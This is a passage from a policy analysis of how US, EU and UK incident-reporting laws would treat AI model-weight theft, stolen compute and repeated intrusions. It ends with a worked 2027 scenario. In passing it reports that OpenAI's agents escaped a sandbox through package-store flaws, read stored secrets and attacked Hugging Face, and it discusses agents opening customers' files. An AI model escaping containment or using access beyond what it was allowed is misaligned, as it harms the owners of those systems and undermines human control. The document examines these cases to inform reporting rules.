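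These arguments justify leaving out routine probing and minor misbehaviour by agents, but they are much weaker for a confirmed theft of frontier weights. By 2024 RAND had counted only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, so even if thefts have become more common since, reports of them would hardly overwhelm a state office. Filing a short notice would also be a small burden compared with the loss. Unauthorised access without copying is probably more common, but the original New York test of increased risk would exclude cases such as an engineer opening the wrong file.

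Arnold and Llerena propose that model theft and loss of control should always be reportable, even if they cause no harm. Other events would be reportable if they were likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Examples include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. This standard is sensible but vague, because a company would have to guess what officials already understand. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the list through rules and drop types of event once people understand them well.

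They would limit the burden of reporting by matching the effort to the event. A few severe incidents need a rapid warning, but many others could go into periodic reports. When a full report would interfere with the response, the company could send a brief notice and supply the details later. Companies could also combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding a problem wouldn't automatically damage their reputation. But officials couldn't tell from an anonymous total that one company had had the same break-in three times.

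One proposed way to keep reporting rules from discouraging tests is to set minimum requirements for testing. A company can't avoid reports by doing fewer risk assessments if the law specifies which assessments it must do. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Repeated escapes from a sandbox might appear in these summaries even if none was a critical safety incident. But the company largely decides how to carry out the assessment, so it could leave the escapes out.

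Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have powers to investigate, because a short statement leaves out most of what matters. They would have asked OpenAI, among other things, how long it took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Answering the second question would have revealed the May and June sightings within days of the attack. Instead, OpenAI disclosed them about five weeks later, in a report whose contents it chose.

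A state emergency agency may have little expertise in AI and no authority over national security, so states also need to pass information to someone who can use it. California and New York can both send incident reports to the federal government. New York's office can also share the summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies, but California's list of reports that officials may pass on doesn't include them.

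### Replacement by a federal law

The three states wrote their laws expecting that Congress might later set a national rule. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. For now, companies have to follow several sets of rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's version "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline.

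Each law lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if the state designates that rule as equivalent. In California and New York, the federal rule's reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The earlier Illinois text also required equivalent independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to follow the federal rule breaks the state law too.

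New York requires a developer that reports an incident to the federal authorities to send the state a copy of the report at the same time. California doesn't, so its emergency office could depend on the federal authorities to tell it about an incident at a company based in California.

Congress could also override the state laws altogether. SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress did this without creating its own reporting duty, developers would no longer have to report even a theft of weights that had injured someone.

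## Rules in NIS2, DORA and SEC disclosure that add repeated incidents together

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three state laws specify when several small incidents add up to one that a developer must report, but some general cybersecurity rules do. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many kinds of companies, including those that run clouds and data centres. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks and other financial firms in the EU. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies with listed shares to tell investors about serious incidents, and a series of smaller incidents can count as a serious one.

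These rules only partly cover AI developers. The NIS2 regulation that contains the test for repeated incidents applies to a list of digital businesses, which includes companies that rent out computing power but not those that only train models. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, though it could dispute this.

### What a cloud provider must report

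Under NIS2, a provider must report an incident if it is "significant". The European Commission defined the term for cloud and data centre providers in its 2024 regulation. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, any of these:

- a direct financial loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of its turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is lower
- the exfiltration of the provider's trade secrets
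- a death, or considerable damage to someone's health

Successful unauthorised access is also significant if it appears malicious and is "capable of causing severe operational disruption".

This rule covers any incident that could cause the loss of trade secrets, which is a lower bar than in the EU's Code of Practice for AI, where someone must at least have gained access to the weights. Unpublished weights are very likely trade secrets, since they are valuable and the developer keeps them confidential. A cloud company that trains its own models would therefore have to report an intruder who could have copied the weights, even if the logs showed that nobody had opened a file.

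A separate test for cloud companies probably covers a customer's weights, which are not the provider's trade secrets. A provider must report any apparently malicious action that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data related to its service. The test has no minimum amount of data or number of customers. Breaking into the provider's storage and copying one customer's model would probably meet it. If the intruder used a key stolen from the customer, the provider could argue that its service had worked as designed.

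Stolen compute is less likely to be reportable. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on spare machines may not touch any data or slow down anyone else's work, which leaves only the test for financial loss. Only the provider's own losses count, including staff overtime, legal and forensic advice, lost revenue and compensation to customers. Fines, insurance premiums and the cost of improving security afterwards are excluded. A customer's loss from paying for the stolen time doesn't count, but a refund from the provider probably does, so a provider that gives refunds would reach the reporting threshold sooner.

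A provider that becomes aware of a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due one month after that notification. The early warning can be very short, but it must indicate whether the provider suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Each EU country's law determines which authority receives the reports, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes.

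### Two incidents within six months

Under the European Commission's regulation, a provider must also treat smaller incidents as one significant incident if they have "occurred at least twice within 6 months", have "the same apparent root cause", and together cause a financial loss above the limit for a single incident. Failed attempts don't count, because an incident under NIS2 has to have compromised data or a service.

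The rule applies only to incidents that are not significant individually. A single malicious compromise of cloud data is already significant, so a provider has to report the first intrusion that reaches customers' files and never needs to add it to a second. The rule matters mainly for stolen computing time, brief outages and accidents.

Financial loss is also the only thing a provider can add up across incidents. A cloud provider must report a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, but two 20-minute outages with the same cause don't count as one of 40 minutes. Likewise, repeated intrusions that each get a little closer to the weight store don't add to the total unless they caused, or could have caused, financial loss. Because the limit includes losses that an incident could have caused, a provider that stopped an expensive theft early can't report only the small amount it lost.

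Adding up losses may matter more when the intruder is the provider's own AI agent. Several of the ordinary tests depend on an action that appears malicious, and the regulation doesn't define "malicious". If an agent opens customers' files while trying to finish a task, the provider could argue that nobody acted with malice. It would still have to report the incident if it affected more than 5% of the service's users in the EU, or more than a million of them. Below those thresholds, repeated lapses by the agent might be reportable only because of their combined financial losses. A company attacked by someone else's agent, by contrast, would normally suspect malice when it found the intrusion, which is enough to meet that part of the tests.

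If incidents with the same cause happen in January, May and September, each is within six months of the next, but the whole series lasts longer than six months. The regulation doesn't specify whether the provider adds up all three losses or only two at a time.

Providers must look for recurring incidents every quarter. Each review needs records from at least the previous six months, because a review of only the latest quarter would miss the link between two incidents four months apart. It also needs cost figures for incidents that seemed too minor to cost anything when they happened.

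The quarterly schedule can delay a report by almost three months. A provider may not become aware that a series amounts to a significant incident until someone adds up the losses, so an intrusion that takes the total over the limit just after one review could go unnoticed until the next. However, the regulation also requires providers to reclassify events when new information becomes available, so a team that notices the connection in the first week can't wait for the quarterly review.

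### DORA's version for financial firms

DORA doesn't apply to AI developers as such, but it would apply to a bank that runs its own models or rents a cluster for them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines the "major" incidents that financial firms must report. Successful malicious access is major by itself if it could lead to data loss. Other incidents are major only if they affect critical services and meet two thresholds from a list that includes costs above €100,000, a duration of more than 24 hours, media coverage and effects in at least two EU countries.

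The test for recurring incidents uses almost the same words as the one for cloud providers, but firms can add up more than money.

| | Cloud and data centre providers (NIS2) | Financial firms (DORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Number and period | At least two within six months | At least two within six months |
| Link between incidents | "The same apparent root cause" | "The same apparent root cause" |
| Combined effect | Financial loss above the limit for one incident | Any effects that would make one incident major |
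| Review | Every quarter | Every month |
| Exemption from the test | None | Microenterprises and certain small financial firms |

Two low-cost outages could therefore become reportable together under DORA if one affected customers in France, the other affected customers in Germany, and they lasted more than 24 hours in total. But the regulation doesn't explain how to combine such effects. A firm could reasonably add the two durations, but it would have to decide whether to count a customer affected by both outages once or twice.

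The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, drafted the rule. Their consultation paper, *CP Draft RTS on classification of ICT incidents* (2023), proposed adding together incidents that occurred within three months and were connected in their root cause, nature, impact and the service concerned. The final regulation extends the period to six months and requires only a shared root cause. Both changes bring in more incidents. For example, incidents in two different services now count together if they stem from the same weakness.

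The ESAs gave two reasons for adding incidents together. DORA defines an incident as a single event or "a series of linked events", which suggested that lawmakers wanted such series covered. Repeated small incidents can also reveal serious faults in how a firm manages risk. The ESAs considered objections that firms would need staff or software to track minor incidents and that authorities might receive too many reports. They concluded that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks, and that the extra work would be small because DORA already required firms to log and classify incidents.

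The ESAs also considered a period of up to 12 months for institutions such as central securities depositories, which keep the official records of who owns shares and bonds. These institutions have fewer incidents, so a short period might never contain two. The final regulation uses six months for every firm that has to apply the test, and its explanation refers only to "a certain period of time". Six months looks like a compromise between three and twelve, and the ESAs' stated reasons don't show that it detects weaknesses better than five or eight months would.

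The payments industry's experience casts some doubt on tests that depend on cost. Under earlier EU rules, payment firms almost never used the economic impact criterion and generally found it too complex, according to the ESAs. The ESAs then set a fixed threshold of €100,000 and listed the costs to include. They rejected a percentage because no single measure of size suited every kind of financial firm. Cloud providers have a similar list of costs, but their threshold can depend on turnover, and their test for recurring incidents has no alternative to financial loss. They may well have the same trouble estimating the combined cost of many small incidents that payment firms had with single large ones.

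The ESAs' *CP on draft RTS and ITS on major incident reporting under DORA* (2023) proposed an initial notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and 24 hours of detecting it. An intermediate report would follow at 72 hours and a final one at a month, in line with NIS2. The 24-hour limit makes little sense for a series of incidents, because a firm may have detected the earliest one months before it added them together. The four-hour limit works better because the firm can meet it no matter when it connects the incidents.

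A provision reproduced in *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), by the Swedish security consultancy Springflod, requires a firm that reports recurring incidents to give the information "in an aggregated form". This saves work, but an authority that sees only totals will find it harder to check whether the incidents had the same cause or whether the firm left one out.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would create a single entry point for incident reports under NIS2, DORA and several other laws. The proposal would change where companies send their reports, but it would not change either test for recurring incidents.

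### The SEC's series of related occurrences

Under rules the US SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days after deciding that it is material. The definition of an incident, quoted in full on the legal site JD Supra, includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" that jeopardises the company's systems or the information in them. The rules don't set a number of occurrences, a time period or a financial threshold for grouping them.

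Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding whether to invest, or if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to the public. One incident affecting several companies may therefore be reportable for some and not for others, according to a JD Supra article on the rules. The theft of a weekend's computing time, for example, could matter to investors in a small cloud company but would be trivial for Microsoft.

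The SEC rejected a fixed financial trigger because some serious harm, such as damage to a company's reputation or competitiveness, is hard to measure in money. Its rule therefore suits the theft of model weights better than a test based on financial loss would. A developer whose best model has been copied may lose no revenue that quarter, but investors would want to know that a competitor could be running it.

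The SEC originally proposed a more explicit rule on repetition, which would have required a company to disclose in its next quarterly or annual report that a series of individually immaterial incidents had become material in total. Many companies objected that they had too many events to pass up to senior management and that keeping and analysing the records would cost too much. Others asked which incidents to add together and over what period. Suggestions included limiting the rule to incidents with the same attacker or vulnerability, or counting attacks on the same systems, processes or controls. One commenter suggested a period of one year and another suggested two years.

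The proposal also had supporters, one of whom argued that companies needed to add incidents together when a skilled and persistent attacker was taking data or intellectual property over a long time. This is a plausible way to steal model weights, because they are large and copying them slowly might attract less attention.

The SEC dropped the proposal. It accepted that the rule might be hard to apply, or might force companies to monitor every immaterial event in case the total became material. It relied instead on the broad definition of an incident and gave two examples of a series. In one, the same attacker makes many small, continuous attacks on a company, similar in form and close in time. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability and together do material harm to the business. In both cases the company can't avoid disclosure by dividing the harm among the attacks.

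The SEC and European tests can give different results when one intruder enters three times through three unrelated weaknesses. An EU provider would not add the incidents together because their root causes differ, but an American company might have to treat them as one series if it could show that the same person was responsible. The rules agree more closely on the hijacked Ray clusters, where rival groups used the same open control page, because the shared weakness links the intrusions under either approach.

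The law firm Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* reads "jeopardizes" as requiring only a threat of damage. On that reading, an intruder's foothold near stored model weights could be an incident before anyone has copied a file. The company would have to disclose it only if it were material, so the broad definition alone wouldn't produce a large number of reports.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI models and are listed companies, so they have to follow the SEC's disclosure rule. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow it directly only once they had reporting duties to the SEC. A listed company must also consider incidents that happen on a supplier's machines. If intruders took a listed company's valuable data from a private AI developer, the listed company would have to consider whether the loss was material to its own investors.

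### Starting the four business days

The deadline runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, so it could try to postpone the deadline by delaying that decision. The SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". Unreasonable delay includes putting off the meeting at which a board committee would normally decide, and rewriting the response plan to allow more time to grade an incident's severity.

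Companies also can't wait until they know everything. The SEC explains that a company may be able to tell that an incident affecting its "crown jewels", its most important systems and information, is material before the investigation ends. An AI developer's leading model weights would surely qualify. Confirmed copying of those weights could start the four-day reporting period even if nobody yet knew who had taken them or how.

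The disclosure is public, unlike a report to a European authority. It must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but a company may leave out technical details that would impede its response. The US Attorney General can delay publication for up to 30 days if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and for another 30 if the danger continues. The Attorney General can add a further 60 days in extraordinary cases involving national security. The theft of a model that could write cyberattacks might justify a delay while other companies repaired their software.

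### Who decides that two causes are the same

The weakest part of the European tests is the requirement that incidents share a root cause, because the company that would have to report them is the first to judge whether they do. Suppose two intruders use keys that two engineers accidentally left in published code. The company could accurately record either two careless mistakes by different people or a single cause, the lack of any check for keys before publication. The rules would add the incidents together only if the company recorded the single cause.

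It helps to ask whether one reasonable repair would have prevented both incidents. An automatic check for keys would have done so here. OpenAI's package store is a harder example. The agents escaped through different flaws in Artifactory, and fixing one would not have closed the other, but cutting the store off from the internet would have blocked both routes. Whether the escapes share a cause therefore depends on whether the company looks at the individual flaws or at the design of its network. This question has limits too, since "better security" would prevent almost anything, which would make every incident part of one series.

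The word "apparent" favours the broader description, because it lets a provider add incidents together when a common cause is likely, without having to prove it. The European Commission's DORA regulation is less consistent, referring to a "similar" apparent root cause in its introductory explanation but to "the same" one in the binding article. The article prevails if they conflict, so a firm could argue that two closely related mistakes were only similar. An authority could reply that the explanation shows what the article was meant to cover.

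A company also has a reason to prefer the narrower answer, because reporting a series discloses the losses to the regulator and suggests that the company failed to fix a known problem.

The European Commission's NIS2 regulation makes it difficult but not impossible for a cloud provider to escape the rule by never looking for the cause of an incident. Providers must assess suspicious events against criteria they have written in advance, compare logs from different systems and check for recurring incidents every quarter. A provider that did none of this would break those duties even if it never had to report a series. However, it has to review an incident after recovery only "where appropriate", and to identify the root cause only "where possible". A team could carry out a brief review and record the cause as unknown. If it did this for two incidents, they would not obviously share a cause.

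The SEC's rule is easier to avoid by handling incidents separately. A company that knows incidents form a series can't hide it by splitting it up, but the SEC deliberately dropped the requirement that might have made companies check every small event for a pattern. If different teams close the tickets and nobody compares them, the company may never discover that the incidents together had a material effect.

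Regulators could narrow this gap by presuming that two intrusions into the same system within six months have the same cause unless the provider has evidence that they don't. This would sometimes combine unrelated incidents, but it would give providers a reason to investigate, and they could correct the report later. Providers must already arrange independent security reviews by people outside the management line of the area under review. Those reviewers could sample incidents marked "cause unknown" and check whether anyone had seriously tried to find the cause.

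## Rules on failed attempts in the power grid and in CIRCIA

The European tests for recurring incidents exclude failed attacks, however many times the attacker tries. American electricity companies have had to report some failed attacks since January 2021, and their experience offers some evidence on whether such a duty is useful and whether the reports overwhelm the people who receive them.

### Order 848 and CIP-008-6

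The US grid regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves the security standards that NERC writes. Before 2021, a company had to report a cyber incident only if the incident had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", the jobs that keep the grid stable. Companies reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016. Yet in 2016 the federal emergency team for industrial control systems responded to 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector, and reports on the Department of Energy's electrical disturbance form included four actual or suspected cyberattacks.

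Some of the 59 cases wouldn't have been reportable under the old rule, because the energy sector also includes oil and gas, and an attack on an office network wouldn't have qualified. But FERC thought the rule might understate the threat. In Order 848, issued in July 2018, FERC told NERC to extend reporting to attempts and to cover two more targets: the electronic boundary around protected systems, and the systems that control or monitor access through it. An intruder would normally have to get past these before reaching the grid's controls, so attacks on them could give an earlier warning.

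The resulting standard, CIP-008-6, applies to systems whose failure could have a high or medium impact on the grid. A company must report a successful compromise within one hour of determining that it happened, and an attempt by the end of the calendar day after it determines that one occurred. Reports go to CISA and to an information-sharing centre that NERC runs for the industry. They must describe the method of attack, how far the intruder got or tried to get, and the actual or intended effect on operations. Companies don't have to say whether the same intruder had tried before.

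Both deadlines start only when the company has made its determination, and CIP-008-6 lets each company write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. NERC's examples of mistyped passwords and suspicious logins are guidance, so a company may use different criteria.

### What the companies reported

The new duty produced few reports. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts two in 2021, eight in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2024. None of these 16 involved a successful compromise that met the standard's definition of a reportable incident. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) gives only one report for 2025, the lowest number so far.

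The three reports from 2024 show how much depends on each company's judgment about which attempts to group together and which to report. One company received 20 alerts about failed logins from an address in Wyoming and another in Florida, and concluded that a single attacker was responsible because both addresses had used the same username. Another filed one report on the two rounds of password guessing that TRC Companies described, although the rounds were about a month apart. A different company might have filed two. The third company reported a foreign address that had scanned its control network until the firewall blocked it. Scanning is common, so other companies have probably seen something similar and not reported it.

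NERC's totals therefore count reports, and the number of attempts or attackers could be quite different. Although the attempts failed, the second round of password guessing locked about 20 accounts and strained the company's help desk.

The team revising the standard argued in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) that companies should report failed attempts because they can recognise a coordinated attack on the grid only if they share what they see. This is a good argument, but spotting such an attack would take far more than a handful of reports a year. NERC acknowledges that it hasn't been able to establish trends in attack methods from the 16 reports it received.

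The low numbers could mean that serious attempts are rare or that companies define them narrowly. Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring The Truth* suggests that companies are missing or leaving out real incidents. It contrasts the eight reports for 2022 with 35 cases, recorded on the Department of Energy's forms, in which a staffed control centre completely lost its ability to monitor or control the grid for at least half an hour. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a software fault or a broken communications line can also cause such a loss. But it does show that the two federal reporting systems measure very different things.

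### The dispute over what counts as an attempt

A review that NERC and its regional bodies began in 2021 provides better evidence for narrow or inconsistent definitions. They examined earlier compliance checks and sent questionnaires to about 30 companies. According to NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022), the number of reports had not materially changed since the standard took effect. Most of the companies had advanced detection tools and well-trained staff, so failing to detect attacks didn't seem to be the main problem. But the standard allowed subjective criteria, and most companies let their staff use some discretion.

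The review recommended a minimum threshold for reporting attempts, so that companies would not have to report every port scan, phishing email or antivirus alert. Reporting all of them would have produced the flood of reports that opponents of such rules worry about.

Later in 2022, ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, gave companies stricter advice than the standard itself. Its *Finding and fixing trouble spots in your Incident Response Program* (2022) said that defining an attempt "should not be a judgment call" and that companies needed formal, documented criteria. Such criteria would make decisions within one company more consistent, but not necessarily more useful. For example, an intruder who tries five passwords a day would never meet a criterion of 10,000 failed logins in an hour, however clear that criterion is.

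NERC's *CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2022) is a formal request to revise the standard. Many companies objected, according to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold SAR Drafting Team* (2023). At another of the team's meetings, a FERC official asked about a phishing email that targeted a particular employee, contained a new or highly relevant malicious link, and was caught. A few members said they would count it as an attempt to compromise. One participant worried that a broader rule would produce too many reports, and another wanted to keep some flexibility because companies build their systems differently.

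The email was a single event that did no damage, so it would never reach a threshold based on the number of events or on harm. But the sender had apparently chosen a target and prepared something for that person, which is much better evidence of intent than a thousand routine scans. A minimum threshold based on signs of targeting would include the email and still leave out the scans.

According to NERC's meeting notes, the drafters agreed in July 2025 on definitions that refer to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data, to bring them closer to NIST's. Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, reported that the revised standard was in its first industry ballot in late summer 2026, with voting due to close in September. That was four years after the review recommended a change. Until a new version takes effect, companies can keep using their own definitions.

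### CIRCIA's test of substantial harm

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in important sectors to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only once CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) quotes the definition of an incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority. The federal definition that NIST uses covers occurrences that "actually or imminently" do so. Leaving out "imminently" excludes most failed attempts, even those that came very close to succeeding.

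The incident must also be substantial. CISA's 2024 proposal lists four kinds of effect, any of which would be enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations
- disruption of the company's business or of its ability to deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, another company that hosts its data, or its supply chain

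Under this test, a developer would not have to report an outsider who spent six months probing its weight store without getting in. Once someone copies the weights, the first effect probably applies, even if no one has been hurt. A developer that reasonably believed on March 1 that an outsider had copied its best model would have to tell CISA by March 4. This requirement would fill much of the gap in the state laws, which generally require a report on stolen weights only after a death or injury.

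CIRCIA requires the company that suffers an incident to report it. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face would have had to report, if the rule covered that company. OpenAI would have had to consider separately whether the takeover of its own package store was a substantial incident. It could have argued that an internal outage of a few hours was not substantial, but it would have struggled to deny a loss of confidentiality, because agents read 956 stored secrets on July 19.

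CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years, or about two reports for every three organisations. CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government the rest. The estimates depend on how many organisations the final rule covers and how they interpret "substantial".

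Although the proposed definition excludes failed attempts, commenters feared it would flood CISA with reports on low-impact incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The power industry's experience doesn't show whether they are right, because its rule covers far fewer organisations and lets them decide what counts as an attempt. CISA would define a substantial incident for everyone and could subpoena companies that didn't report.

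CISA missed several deadlines for completing the rule. It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final provisions and the starting date were not public then. National Law Review expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

In the meantime, companies can report attempts voluntarily. On November 9 CISA introduced a more detailed form that uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to describe what an intruder did. If two companies use the same terms for the same technique, CISA is more likely to notice that one group may have attacked both. This could also help with failed attempts, but only if companies choose to report them.

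### Whether AI companies fall under these rules

CIRCIA would probably cover the largest AI developers and cloud companies. Information technology is one of its 16 sectors, and under the proposal an organisation in a covered sector would have to report if it is too large to count as a small business. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) explains that some organisations would also qualify under sector-specific criteria, regardless of size. For information technology, the 2024 proposal includes companies that knowingly supply the federal government with software or services, and many AI developers would also qualify this way.

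The final rule could be narrower. CISA asked in 2026 for suggestions for changing or removing the size test. It had also based its descriptions of the sectors on older government plans, many from 2015, that were not written to define who a regulation covers, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Under a narrower rule, a developer that sells nothing to the government might be able to argue that it is not covered.

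The grid standards don't currently cover a data centre just because it uses a lot of electricity, though that may be starting to change. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) reports that NERC is developing criteria for registering organisations connected with "computational loads", a term that suggests large data centres. Texas RE listed the planned steps as a vote in September 2026, consideration by NERC's board in December and a second phase of work in 2027.

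Registration wouldn't necessarily make CIP-008-6 apply. Even if it did, the standard is about protecting the grid. It might require a report of an attempt to take over the equipment that controls a data centre's power supply, but not of an attempt to copy a model from the same building.

### Standing notices in health contracts

The US health-privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, define a security incident more broadly than CIRCIA does. The definition covers "attempted or successful" unauthorised access to information, as well as interference with a system's operation. A company that handles patient records for a hospital must promise in its contract to report any security incident it becomes aware of. An AI developer that processes such records would normally have to make the same promise.

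Taken literally, this would require the company to notify the hospital of every failed login. To avoid that, lawyers wrote the notice into the contract. In a typical clause, the parties acknowledge that pings (messages that check whether a machine is online), port scans and failed logins happen all the time, and agree that the contract itself serves as notice of them. The company must report an attempt separately only if it leads to unauthorised access to patient information or another outcome named in the contract.

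The clause avoids a lot of pointless paperwork, but the hospital learns nothing from the notice, which is the same whether the company sees ten failed logins a month or ten million, and whether they are random or all aimed at one doctor's account. The contract could exclude targeted or coordinated attempts from the standing notice and require the company to report them individually. It could also require a quarterly count of the rest, which would at least reveal a sudden change.

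### The UK bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill goes further than CIRCIA by covering some incidents that did no harm. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons held its first main debate on it in January 2026. As introduced, the bill defines an incident as an event that has, or is capable of having, an adverse effect on the operation or security of a system. Operators would have to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

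The bill would also bring data centres under the UK's cybersecurity rules, generally those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Large AI training sites in Britain would exceed either limit. Operators would have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact on their service, as well as those that did. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, companies provide data on near misses mainly when they already have a serious incident to report.

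The number of reports this produces would depend on what "could have" means. Almost any failed login could have had a significant impact if the password had been right and the account powerful enough. A regulator would probably have to limit the duty to cases where the intruder got past at least one real barrier, such as when someone gains control of a cooling system but is removed before changing anything. A customer's stolen key would be a harder case, because a thief could use it to copy a model without endangering the data centre's own service.

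## One series of intrusions under every rule, and how a threshold is chosen

European and American rules on intrusions are easiest to compare when they apply to the same events. Suppose a cloud company also trains a frontier model. It earns more than $500 million a year, its shares trade in New York, it sells access to its model in Europe, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The following events are invented and take place in 2027, when all three state laws are in force:

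- **January 11:** Someone makes forty failed attempts to log in to the store that holds the model's weights, all from one network.
- **March 1:** An intruder gets into a training cluster with a credential stolen from a contractor and runs jobs on idle chips. This costs the company €300,000.
- **May 10:** Ten weeks later, an intruder uses the same credential, which nobody had cancelled. This costs another €300,000.
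- **June 7:** An intruder reads part of a weight file. The logs show no sign that any of it left the company's network.

To keep the dates simple, we assume staff notice each event on the day it happens. The intruder could not reach customer data or any saved copy of a model from the idle chips.

### When each report is due

| Rule | Failed logins, January 11 | Cluster intrusions, March 1 and May 10 | Weight file read, June 7 |
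|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | None | None in March; early warning by May 11 and fuller notification by May 13 | Early warning by June 8, fuller notification by June 10 |
| EU Code of Practice | None | None, if the intruder never touched the model | Initial report by June 12 |
| California, New York and Illinois | None | None | None, unless the access leads to a death or injury |
| SEC disclosure | None | Probably none, since €600,000 is small for this company | By June 15, if the company decides on June 9 that the incident is material |
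| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | None | By March 4 and May 13, if a contractor's stolen credential counts as a supply-chain compromise | By June 10, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial |
| DORA, if the victim were a bank | None | After the first intrusion, if it hit a critical service for more than 24 hours | Report due, if it hit a critical service and could lead to data loss |
| CIP-008-6, if the target were a protected grid system | By the end of January 12, if the company's own criteria make this an attempt | Within an hour of confirming each compromise | Within an hour of confirming the compromise |

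The CIRCIA dates assume that CISA's final rule matches its proposal and is in force by March 2027. DORA and CIP-008-6 don't apply to this company, but they show what a bank or an electricity company would face.

NIS2 is the only rule in the table under which adding the two losses clearly changes the result. Its limit is €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a company this large, with turnover above €10 million, has a limit of €500,000. Each intrusion caused a loss of €300,000, so only the combined loss of €600,000 exceeds the limit. A provider with a turnover of less than €6 million would have had to report the first intrusion, because its limit would be below €300,000.

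The result could change depending on which costs the company counts. If €60,000 of each €300,000 went on a new login system, which the European Commission doesn't count as a loss, the total would be €480,000 and the company would have nothing to report. But it can't wait for the invoices, because the limit includes losses an incident could cause, and the regulation calls for estimates where actual amounts are unknown. On May 10 the company already knows about the first €300,000, so expected losses of just over €200,000 from the second intrusion would put it over the limit.

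Reaching that conclusion requires information from several departments. The security team knows that the credential was the same, the finance department knows what March cost, and the lawyers know the limit. An article on Mondaq recommends including lawyers in severity assessments so that everyone works from the same facts. It also mentions that cleared defence contractors must tell the Department of War about cyber incidents within 72 hours, which could add another report.

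The NIS2 result also depends on the intruder having access only to idle chips. An intruder on a real training cluster can often also reach training data or a partly trained model. These are probably trade secrets, so the company would have to send an early warning by March 2. For AI developers, the test for recurring incidents will therefore matter less often than this example suggests.

### Why the rules disagree

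The January logins are reportable only under the grid standard, and then only if they meet the company's own criteria. FERC wanted early warning of attacks, while the other rules require actual compromise or harm. In June, the company's report under the Code would still have to include the logins if the team found that they had led to the incident. According to the Code's text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. The weight file was read 147 days after the failed logins, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would no longer have the January records to compare.

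CIRCIA could require a report in March, two months before NIS2 does, because part of CISA's proposal concerns how an intruder got in, which National Law Review summarises as "significant third-party compromise". One contractor's stolen credential may not count as significant, so it is uncertain whether a report would be due in March. A bank's duty would be clearer, since a single loss of €300,000 is well above DORA's €100,000 cost threshold.

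The rules differ most on access to the weight file. Access alone is enough under the Code, and a possible loss of trade secrets is enough under NIS2, but the state laws require a death or injury. That requirement fits poorly with California's reasons for its law. Lawmakers said in the act's findings that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy). Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a good example of an emerging risk, but the findings can't easily override the act's clear definition.

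The SEC deadline is the hardest to predict. Part of a weight file is usually not enough to run a model, so the company might decide that investors wouldn't care. But an intruder could copy a model in pieces over several months, so the company should search its logs for earlier reads of other parts of the file before deciding.

No outside authority would receive reports of the whole series. The national authority under NIS2 would hear about the cluster and the weight file, and the AI Office would hear about the weight file and anything the company connected to it. The state offices would hear nothing. Only the company could see all four events together, so its internal threshold for escalation matters more than any reporting deadline.

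### The break-even probability

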